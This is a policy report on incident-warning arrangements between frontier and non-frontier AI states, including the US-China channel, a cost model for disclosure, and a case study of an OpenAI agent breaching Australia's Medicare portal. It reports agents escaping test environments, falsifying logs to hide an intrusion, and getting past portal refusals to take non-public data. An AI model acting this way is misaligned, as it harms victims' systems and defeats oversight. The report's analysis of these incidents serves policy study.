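# What states without frontier AI could offer frontier AI states in exchange for warnings of AI incidents

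## Who would warn whom, and about what?

An AI incident warning is a timely notice from one government to another about an AI event that has harmed, or may soon harm, people or systems in the second state. Governments already exchange such notices about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. No similar worldwide arrangement exists for AI, although a system running in one country can do damage in almost any other.

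The AI systems most likely to cause serious trouble come from few places. The United States and China make the most powerful models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with China slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A frontier AI state is one whose companies or laboratories build the most capable systems, which in 2026 means the United States and China. Every other state, or bloc of states such as the EU, is a non-frontier state. A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to bargain.

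A state that doesn't build frontier AI may still understand it well. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 op-ed by Lee and Hedlin, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, against $15 million for CAISSI (earlier CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Britain can examine a frontier model about as well as anyone, but it still depends on others to tell it when one goes wrong in an American or Chinese laboratory. Like every other non-frontier state, it must consider what it could offer in return for those warnings.

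### Three kinds of warning

An attack warning concerns the actions of a third party. An AI developer or its government might notice that a criminal group or an intelligence service is using the developer's model to break into foreign systems. The state that passes this on has done nothing wrong itself. Governments have experience with similar cooperation, as members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime run a round-the-clock contact network for police.

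A failure warning concerns a system under the warning state's own jurisdiction. In 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That year an OpenAI model also entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service. To warn of such an event, a government has to report that one of its own companies was at fault.

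A capability warning comes before anything has happened. A laboratory has trained a model that can, say, find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, and other countries would like time to patch their systems before anyone can use it. Anthropic held Mythos to a limited release for similar reasons. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh think the episode changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier risk, and they report significant concern among their Chinese counterparts too. The warning also reveals to foreigners what a laboratory has before its competitors know.

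An AI failure can look just like an attack to the state it affects. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche asking in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that an AI agent inside its sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate intrusion. Rivals are interested in failure warnings because a prompt notice can prevent retaliation. A small ally of the United States is unlikely to mistake an American company's runaway agent for an act of war, so for most non-frontier states the value of a warning is the hours gained to shut off access and look for damage.

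Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude clearly adversarial acts by states, which they would handle through other channels. Their definition covers failures, thefts and attacks by non-state groups, but not a dangerous unreleased model on a company's servers, because no event has taken place.

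### The path of a warning

A warning starts with the developer, who may not notice that something is wrong. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account repeated by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A developer may also see only part of an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a company sees its model give help with a weapon, or loses the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to a thief, but never sees the resulting harm because it occurs outside the company's own systems.

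The developer must then tell its government, and someone in that government must decide whether to warn other countries. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could agree on a threshold for notifying each other, each would need a domestic system that makes the large AI companies report serious incidents. He expects each side would assign technical staff to the job.

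The warning then has to get through, and US-China hotlines have a poor record. Karson and Koh report that Chinese officials did not pick up after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. They also note that the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Even an answered call can fail if the person who answers cannot judge what an escaped agent or a stolen model means.

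A developer can shorten this path by sending a company notice directly to the affected government instead of going through its own. This removes two of the places where a warning can stop, but it also means the company alone decides what to disclose and when.

### What developers must report at home

The second step, from company to government, is weak in both frontier states. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two federal bills that would help, an AI incident reporting bill and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Leading companies have promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to find and fix safety problems, but the accord doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing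 ways for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, and another body would have to enforce its recommendations.

Lee and Hedlin's claim is about rules written for AI. General law on cyberattacks and data breaches may still apply when an AI agent breaks into a network, though lawmakers did not write it with a model escaping its test environment in mind.

Some US states have gone further. California's SB 53 makes developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents", but most of its triggers require harm to have occurred. Gomez and colleagues read the law as covering the theft of a model's weights only if death, injury or property damage results. The law's threshold for the gravest harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues find one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is a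 model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. The EU's AI Act is similarly weighted towards harm already done. This makes such rules less useful to other countries, because a warning is most valuable before the damage, when the Californian duty mostly does not yet apply. A state law also cannot oblige the federal government to pass information on to other countries.

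Chinese officials have more power over their companies but do not seem to have much more information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, has recently demanded behavioural controls, traceable models, security tests and protection against loss of control. Officials from the CAC and the state planning commission have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin do not list a duty to report AI incidents among these requirements, but they say the CAC could still define reporting procedures. At least four bodies divide oversight between them, and many of the best technical people work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records.

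The op-ed does not survey Chinese law, and a general cybersecurity rule may fill part of the gap. But Karson and Koh also call incident reporting in both countries underdeveloped, and they have no reason to exaggerate the obstacles, since they want a channel soon. They do see progress in China, whose 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

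### The US-China channel

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met China's economic chief He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks took place within the trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so the two governments are discussing AI alerts alongside tariffs. Karson and Koh see a danger in this because China has previously sought concessions in return for joining a bilateral mechanism. They expect China not to seek them this time only if both governments believe they need the channel.

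Five days later the two presidents ended their Washington summit "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government issued its own summary instead. China's foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the same channel and dialogue but called the technology "super intelligence", a term it says both leaders agreed to use (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

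Bessent added on 10 November that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later public statements still left open who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, and what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The answer affects who should staff the channel, because a channel for stolen models needs a contact in law enforcement or intelligence, while a market crash is a matter for finance ministries.

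Chinese officials appear to have considered similar questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, drew on people close to the negotiations to give an agenda for November's US-China AI dialogue. The two sides would work out what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should follow if one side failed to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would go well beyond Karson and Koh's design, which is voluntary and has no enforceable commitments.

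Trump and Xi's summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced very little about the channel. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of these accounts mentions incident alerts.

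By early December, public reporting had not established whether the AI talks due in November took place, or what was agreed if they did. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an op-ed of 24 November, still expected them that month. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short item on a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November without naming a source. There would soon be another opportunity, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi would meet within days, for the fourth time that year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

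The channel, as its founders describe it, offers third countries no warnings. Each government undertakes to notify the other, and neither summary mentions passing alerts on to other states. The trigger Triolo considers likely is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems "in either country", so an American agent in an Australian or French network would not prompt an alert, even if both governments kept their promises. A non-frontier state might benefit indirectly if the channel stopped a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but it would learn nothing about its own exposure.

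Karson and Koh defend limiting membership to two parties because two are easier to coordinate than twenty and bring fewer competing agendas. Their design also leaves room for others to join later. This is reasonable advice for getting a line installed, but it lets everyone put off considering what a third country is owed until the two founders have settled everything else. Yuyuan Tantian's piece calls for more countries to have a voice in AI discussions but doesn't propose sharing alerts with them.

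### Proposals for wider notification

The most direct proposal for including other states followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. In December 2025 Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France investigated, and xAI adjusted the product only in countries where such images were illegal. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a standing network of national AI safety institutes from Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China added. Members would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. The larger economies would also sign notification agreements, which could take effect within months and would require each party to make at least a minimum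 response under its own law.

Grok is an odd case on which to base a warning system, because everyone could see the images. Governments lacked a joint response, and they would have learned little from a notice within 48 hours. The network is better suited to hidden failures, but an institute can share only what companies have told it, which is the weak step described above. The article appeals to the common interest of all countries but offers the two frontier states nothing specific for taking part.

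Any such network would also need a rule for sorting incidents, or its members would receive more notices than they could handle. Gomez and colleagues built one from existing practice in health, finance and AI law. An assessor checks the incident against eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help to cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, as they may for military uses? |
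| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should count together? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need more than one country? |
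| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident expose a flaw that other systems or countries share? |

The result is one of three verdicts: escalate, for incidents that need international coordination; alert, for those that need shared information or support; or discard. The third criterion is based on the International Health Regulations, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

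Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents. They classed five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI and the Grok images, which qualified only when counted together. They classed two as "alert" and discarded three: a military targeting system, an alleged plot to use ricin, and a case in which a credible sign of danger never reached the people who needed it. The test worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, and poorly for slow harms spread over many people. It was a desk exercise by the framework's designers, so it provides little evidence of how officials would apply the criteria under pressure.

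Much would depend on how they read "loss of control". On a literal reading, an agent that leaves its test environment and enters a foreign government's network meets the third criterion, so the incident would be escalated. But the loss-of-control case among the ten, in which an autonomous agent pursued aims its developer did not intend, was rated only an alert.

Neither scheme covers capability warnings. The institutes' exchange begins when a harm crosses a border. Gomez and colleagues accept that a developer's own tests may reveal a danger before release, but they apply their criteria to what people observe once a model is in use. A government that wanted notice of the next model like Mythos in time to patch its hospitals' systems would have to ask for it separately.

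## What does a warning cost the state that gives it?

The disclosure cost of a warning is everything a state expects to lose by telling another country about a failure in one of its own laboratories. Its intelligence services, the company concerned and the ministers in office each bear some of the loss, and the ministers may care most about their own share. A non-frontier state that wants warnings has to offer something that outweighs these losses or find a way to reduce them.

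### Secrets and unpatched flaws

An account of an AI incident is also evidence of the model's capabilities. When OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, it referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as Henrys reported in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* (2026). The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable", according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* (2026). Foreign intelligence services learned from this that a stronger model was in testing and roughly what it could do to a well-run company. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security firm Tolmo, thought this revealed less than it seemed to, because his firm's agents were already getting similar results without the latest models. If he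 is right, such disclosures will do less harm to the state that makes them as other developers catch up.

Arms control has an older version of this problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that treaties often fail because the monitoring that would prove a state's compliance would also expose it to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this "transparency-security tradeoff" to AI. It argues that arms control for AI in general has poor prospects, since the same technology has civilian and military uses, but that limits on superintelligence have better prospects. Simple precautions, such as keeping military AI out of the data centres that train the most advanced models, would reduce what an inspector could learn.

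An incident warning reveals much less than an inspection. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, says that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital network, the affected state needs dates, network addresses, the accounts the agent used and some idea of what the agent was trying to do, but it doesn't need access to the model's weights or training.

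The details that make a warning useful are often the ones its sender would most like to remove. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes notices about offensive military AI operations that could harm civilians. These notices would confirm only that an internal review took place and what it concluded about proportionality, and the evidence would stay secret. Such a notice might satisfy a legislature, but it would not help a technician looking for an intruder.

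Governments also use these models. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) describes how states conceal the tasks, data and models used in their diplomatic and intelligence work, while developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. If the model that failed also sorts intelligence reports, a rival learns from the warning where to probe. A Carnegie Endowment (2012) essay on nuclear weapons criticised advocates of openness for rarely asking whether it could weaken deterrence. The same question arises when a state admits a fault in a system it relies on for defence.

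A warning may also expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Suppose an AI agent got into a foreign network through an unknown flaw in widely used software. The state giving the warning runs that software too and would like to patch its own systems before the news spreads, but the affected state needs to know immediately. Once warned, the affected state must tell hospitals, utilities and contractors, any of whom may talk, and its own intelligence agency may prefer to exploit the flaw. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that critical infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", because some systems cannot stop running for an update and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. A known flaw can therefore stay open for years or even decades, which gives even a willing government a reason to delay its warning.

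All of these losses grow if the recipient leaks. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepted that sharing intelligence creates risks for both national agencies and international inspectors, though he considered sharing critical to verifying arms control. Before warning Australia, for example, the United States has to consider who else might see what it shares. Even a friendly recipient can have a poorly defended foreign ministry, a parliament that demands documents, or AI companies that would like to know how an American model works.

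### Liability, markets and blame

A government that passes on a company's admission in a warning may be giving a foreign authority the evidence for a fine, a lawsuit or sanctions against one of its own companies. Without that admission, the victim of an AI attack may not know who was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken in. Its cofounder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory, but it did not know which one until OpenAI's admission on 21 July. The size of the legal risk depends on the recipient's law, so the recipient can reduce it, for instance by promising lighter penalties to those who report in time.

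Loss of market confidence is harder to measure. OpenAI made its disclosure while its executives were preparing for a possible share listing to help raise the billions it needed for growth. Investors had reason to ask how an agent could run uncontrolled for days, and three cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the episode raised new questions about the company's safety procedures. But OpenAI had no public share price that could fall, and Reuters reported no figure for lost customers. Fear of such losses is reasonable and may influence a company's decision whether to disclose, even if the losses never come. A government that wants its companies to win foreign markets shares that fear.

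A warning can also bring blame at home. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, responded to OpenAI's admission by calling for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an American administration that prefers to shield the industry from regulation, and such an administration has little wish to give its opponents examples to use. A formal warning is more awkward than a company's blog post because it records when officials knew. Chinese leaders don't face the political obstacles that hold up AI rules in Washington, as Lee and Hedlin observe, but an official in Beijing may still fear having to answer to superiors for a failure.

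### Inviting sabotage

The most serious of these risks is that a warning could provoke an attack on the project it describes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power will try to disable a rival's AI project if the rival seems likely to gain a monopoly on superintelligence or to lose control of it, which would endanger every state. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

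Their ladder of possible actions starts with spying on a developer's staff and offices. The next steps are covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes and, finally, wider hostilities. To justify acting, a rival needs only to believe that a project poses an unacceptable risk. A government that reports losing control of its most powerful model gives rivals very strong evidence of such a risk.

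This theory concerns bids for dominance, and most incidents will fall far below that level. An agent that breaks into a website to cheat on a test is embarrassing, but it hardly justifies bombing a data centre. The theory also gives states reasons to be open. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell a destabilising project from an ordinary commercial service, so that they have less reason to attack everything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff is stable only if countries can see much of each other's progress. If they can, a rival's spies may already know much of what a warning would tell them, so keeping quiet would protect less than it appears to.

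The United States and the Soviet Union faced a more dangerous version of this problem. Their Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 emphasised using the hotline to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024). Admitting an accident was unpleasant, but leaving the other side to guess what had happened could have been fatal. Few non-frontier states have the means or the motive to sabotage an American laboratory, so warning them creates a risk of sabotage mainly when the warning might leak to the other frontier state.

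### Why states keep quiet about others

States sometimes conceal incidents that were not their fault. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study why the United States hid other countries' violations of nuclear rules, and identify two dangers in publicizing them. A state that learns how many others are cheating expects less disgrace if it cheats too, which they call the pessimism mechanism. A state that learns of a violation that directly endangers it may break the rules to defend itself, which they call the threat mechanism.

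Their formal model has three states. State A decides whether to break a rule. An enforcer sees what A did, knows how severely it can punish A, and chooses whether to reveal or obscure any violation. If the enforcer reveals it, A can return to compliance and be forgiven, or continue and be punished. State B then decides whether to follow the rule itself, and it knows about A's violation only if the enforcer has revealed it. An enforcer with enough leverage to bring A back into compliance should reveal the violation. An enforcer without that leverage may do better to stay silent, because if it went public, A would continue and B would break the rule too. Declassified American documents fit this pattern, showing that US leaders obscured violations when they thought a nuclear programme was irreversible and would lead others to follow, and otherwise shared what they knew.

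AI has few binding international rules to break, so the pessimism mechanism rarely applies yet. The threat mechanism is easier to imagine. If Washington learned that a Chinese AI agent had entered a third country's power grid, it might worry that telling the victim would make countries in the region rush to acquire offensive AI. But the evidence covers only one government and one field, nuclear programmes, which develop over years. An intruder in a power grid leaves a government much less time to benefit from staying silent.

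According to *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019), states often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they learned of it. An international organisation can help if it can receive secret intelligence, act on it and keep it secret. After the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The paper also found a drawback, since the states supplying the intelligence gain subtle leverage.

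A body with similar protections could make it less risky for states to give AI warnings by reducing the danger of leaks. But the IAEA's members were informing on other states. A government reporting on its own laboratory would benefit less from secure handling, because it also has to consider liability and blame.

### Warnings about third parties

A state avoids most of these problems when the danger comes from someone else. A government that passes on news of a terrorist plot reveals no laboratory's capabilities and admits no fault, so it gives nobody grounds to sue it or demand that a minister resign. It still puts the source of the information at risk, but that risk is low enough that the United States has made such warnings standard practice, even for adversaries.

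The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn* directive, signed in July 2015, requires an American intelligence agency that has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. In doubtful cases officers should lean towards warning, and they can deliver the message anonymously and remove anything that would identify the source.

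The agency may waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign partner that supplied the information. One senior officer confirms that the threat is credible, and a different one decides on any waiver. The directive gives nobody a legally enforceable right to a warning. It still appeared to be in force in July 2026, based on a list from the Federation of American Scientists.

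The best-known recent case is the US warning before the attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy warned publicly that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and American officials warned the Russian government privately. The private warning named the hall, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, but suggested that the attack could come within days. Gunmen struck 15 days after the embassy's notice, as DW noted, and killed 144 people. Three days before the attack, Vladimir Putin had dismissed Western warnings as "provocative statements".

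Washington received nothing for warning Russia before the Moscow attacks. The White House spokesman John Kirby said afterwards that there would be no security assistance between the two countries and that the United States had simply had a duty to warn, according to VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024). American officials had given Iran a similar warning in January 2024, before bombings in Kerman killed 95 people. Russia has also warned the United States, telling American officials in 2011 about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother two years later.

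These warnings had drawbacks for the United States, though small ones. Officials and experts told the Sun Journal that it is unusual to tell an adversary the specific target of an attack, because doing so can reveal how the United States obtained the information. The same intelligence pointed to a danger for Americans in Russia, so Washington had its own reason to give the warning. After the attack, Asiedu and Jacobson (2024) had to explain in *US warning Russia about a terror attack* that the warning did not mean the United States had ordered it. Outsiders can't count the warnings that agencies decided not to give, so the known cases may make the practice look more generous than it is.

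A state should lose only slightly more by warning of a third party's AI attack. Ruhl imagines China discovering that a laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China would lose little by calling Washington. The United States would lose more by giving a warning if criminals were using an American company's model, because the warning would show that the company's safeguards had failed and how closely the company can watch its users.

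The duty to warn does not cover most AI incidents, however. It is limited to killing, serious injury and kidnapping, so it would not apply to an AI agent that copies health records. Another directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists serious cyberattacks on American and allied systems, but it governs urgent reports to American leaders and creates no duty to warn the ally.

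### When would a state warn?

A simple condition brings these costs together with what other states might offer. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state that knows of an incident should warn if:

A + p(B + L) > C

A is the help a state can get only by warning. B is the value of the continuing benefits that other states would withdraw if they discovered it had concealed an incident. L is the further loss from being found out, such as heavier penalties, retaliation, and secrets that come out anyway. p is the chance of being found out, and C is the disclosure cost.

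The condition follows from comparing two outcomes. A state that warns receives A, keeps B and loses C, which leaves it with A + B − C. A state that conceals keeps B if nobody finds out, but loses B and suffers L if somebody does. If the probability of discovery is p, it has B − p(B + L) on average. Warning is better when A + B − C > B − p(B + L), which simplifies to A + p(B + L) > C.

Take A = 2, B = 8 and L = 4:

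| Situation | p | C | A + p(B + L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is unlikely | 0.3 | 10 | 5.6 | Conceal |
| Discovery is likely | 0.7 | 10 | 10.4 | Warn |
| Discovery is unlikely, but disclosure costs less | 0.3 | 5 | 5.6 | Warn |

With C at 10, the state warns only if the chance of discovery, p, is above two in three. With C at 5, it warns if p is above one in four. The kind of offer matters as well as its size. If p stays at 0.3 and C at 10, the continuing benefits (B) would have to rise from 8 to nearly 23 before the state would warn, whereas help tied directly to the warning (A) would only have to rise from 2 to about 6.5. This is because a state that conceals an incident still has a good chance of keeping B but never receives A.

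For a warning about a third party, C might be 1. A state with A at 2 would then warn even if nobody could ever find out that it had stayed silent. Moscow offered no help, so A was zero on this narrow definition. The condition therefore leaves out Washington's reasons for warning, which were a standing rule and the safety of Americans in Russia.

### Four tests of an offer

A conditional offer is a benefit that the offering state can and would withhold if no warning came. Each of the offers that non-frontier states might make has to pass four tests:

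- Is it valuable? The frontier state must want it enough for it to count against C. Sceptics of middle-power leverage expect most offers to fail here.
- Can it be withheld? A state cannot bargain with something it must provide by law, or that the frontier state can get elsewhere. A software patch published for everyone rewards those who kept quiet as much as those who warned.
- Would it be withheld? A country with an intruder in its hospitals will want to help stop the attack whether or not anyone warned it, and it may not be willing to shut out an ally's products over a late notice. If the frontier state expects it to give way, B is worth nothing in the calculation.
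- Does it act in time? Officials may have only hours to decide. A benefit that arrives next year can influence them only if they already know, that night, that it depends on the warning.

Some offers lower C, which is what a state loses by giving a warning. One example is an offer to keep the contents of the warning secure. Such an offer is easier to make conditional on a warning, because a state that stays silent has disclosed nothing that needs protecting. The states making the offer therefore don't have to threaten to withhold it.

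### Who knows, and who decides?

The condition assumes a single rational actor that knows about the incident. OpenAI's agent began trying to leave its test environment around 9 July 2026 and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. The two companies first spoke about it around 20 July. No offer from a foreign government could have produced a warning during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agent was behind it.

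The case also complicates p. Hugging Face discovered the break-in by itself, so the chance that someone would notice it was high. But a state considering concealment cares about the separate chance that someone would trace it to OpenAI.

In other incidents, no one party has all the information, as in the cases from Gomez and colleagues where the developer never sees the harm. A government that hears only from the developer has no reliable figure for any term in the condition.

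Governments can also avoid knowing about incidents they would have to report. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that its proposed duty starts only when a state formally determines that an operation has reached a certain level, so an executive can escape the duty by never making the determination. An agreement to report "serious" AI incidents would have the same weakness if the frontier state alone decided what was serious. The paper finds no fix within the notification rule itself and suggests tying the duty to an earlier step, the authorisation of the operation. A runaway agent has no authorisation date, but the duty might instead be tied to the start of a risky test.

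Finally, a warning carries different risks for an AI company and its government. Private companies control most of the data on AI failures, as Wilkinson and colleagues note. A company thinks first about lawsuits, customers and investors, while its government may worry more about China. A benefit to the US government, such as an ally's support in a trade dispute, gives the company's engineers no reason to report an incident.

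## What happened when an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government 83 days later. How officials handled the notice is unusually well documented, because on 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, arranges them by date and hour.

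### From the break-in to the prime minister's office

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got past the blocks and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some early reports give the US date, 18 June.

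The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". That description seems too favourable for one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare's website. Documents tabled in November show that the agent tried to get non-public information there, although it obtained only public information.

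OpenAI did not notice the break-in for weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. It took another 29 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". During those weeks Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

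At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", summarised what the model had read and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The agency's cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 pm the next day, a Friday, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox, and began to assess it. The team started technical checks on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

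| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email sits unnoticed | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Services Australia assesses and confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
| The news travels to senior offices | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

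OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days of delay. A foreign government's offer could have shortened only the second stage, the month in which OpenAI knew about the breach but did not disclose it. Before that, the company had nothing to report, and afterwards the delay was Australia's.

### Did the US government know?

The Australian accounts do not establish whether the US government knew about the breach before the Australian government did, and they describe no US warning. OpenAI had no general duty to tell US officials. Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of Congress, said that he and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. Fortune (2026) reported this on 7 September, three days before OpenAI emailed Australia.

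This does not rule out that someone in an American agency knew, because Congress is separate from the administration. If officials did know, either OpenAI chose to tell them or they found out themselves. The Medicare case shows what a non-frontier state can get from a company, but it can't show whether such a state could persuade the US government to pass on a warning, because the government may have had nothing to pass on.

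Australia also directed its response at the company. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a "rapid review" of the incident. Under the department's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, the review was to advise on reporting rules, how Australian agencies share information, AI firms' duties, the adequacy of the law and the security of government networks. None of these topics covers what another government should tell Australia. The document mentions Australia's work on common international standards for incident reporting only as background.

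### What Australia held

Publicity was Australia's quickest way to put pressure on OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He also described it in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed that OpenAI had disclosed it late, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). OpenAI apologised within five days and agreed to send Kwon to a parliamentary hearing, SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

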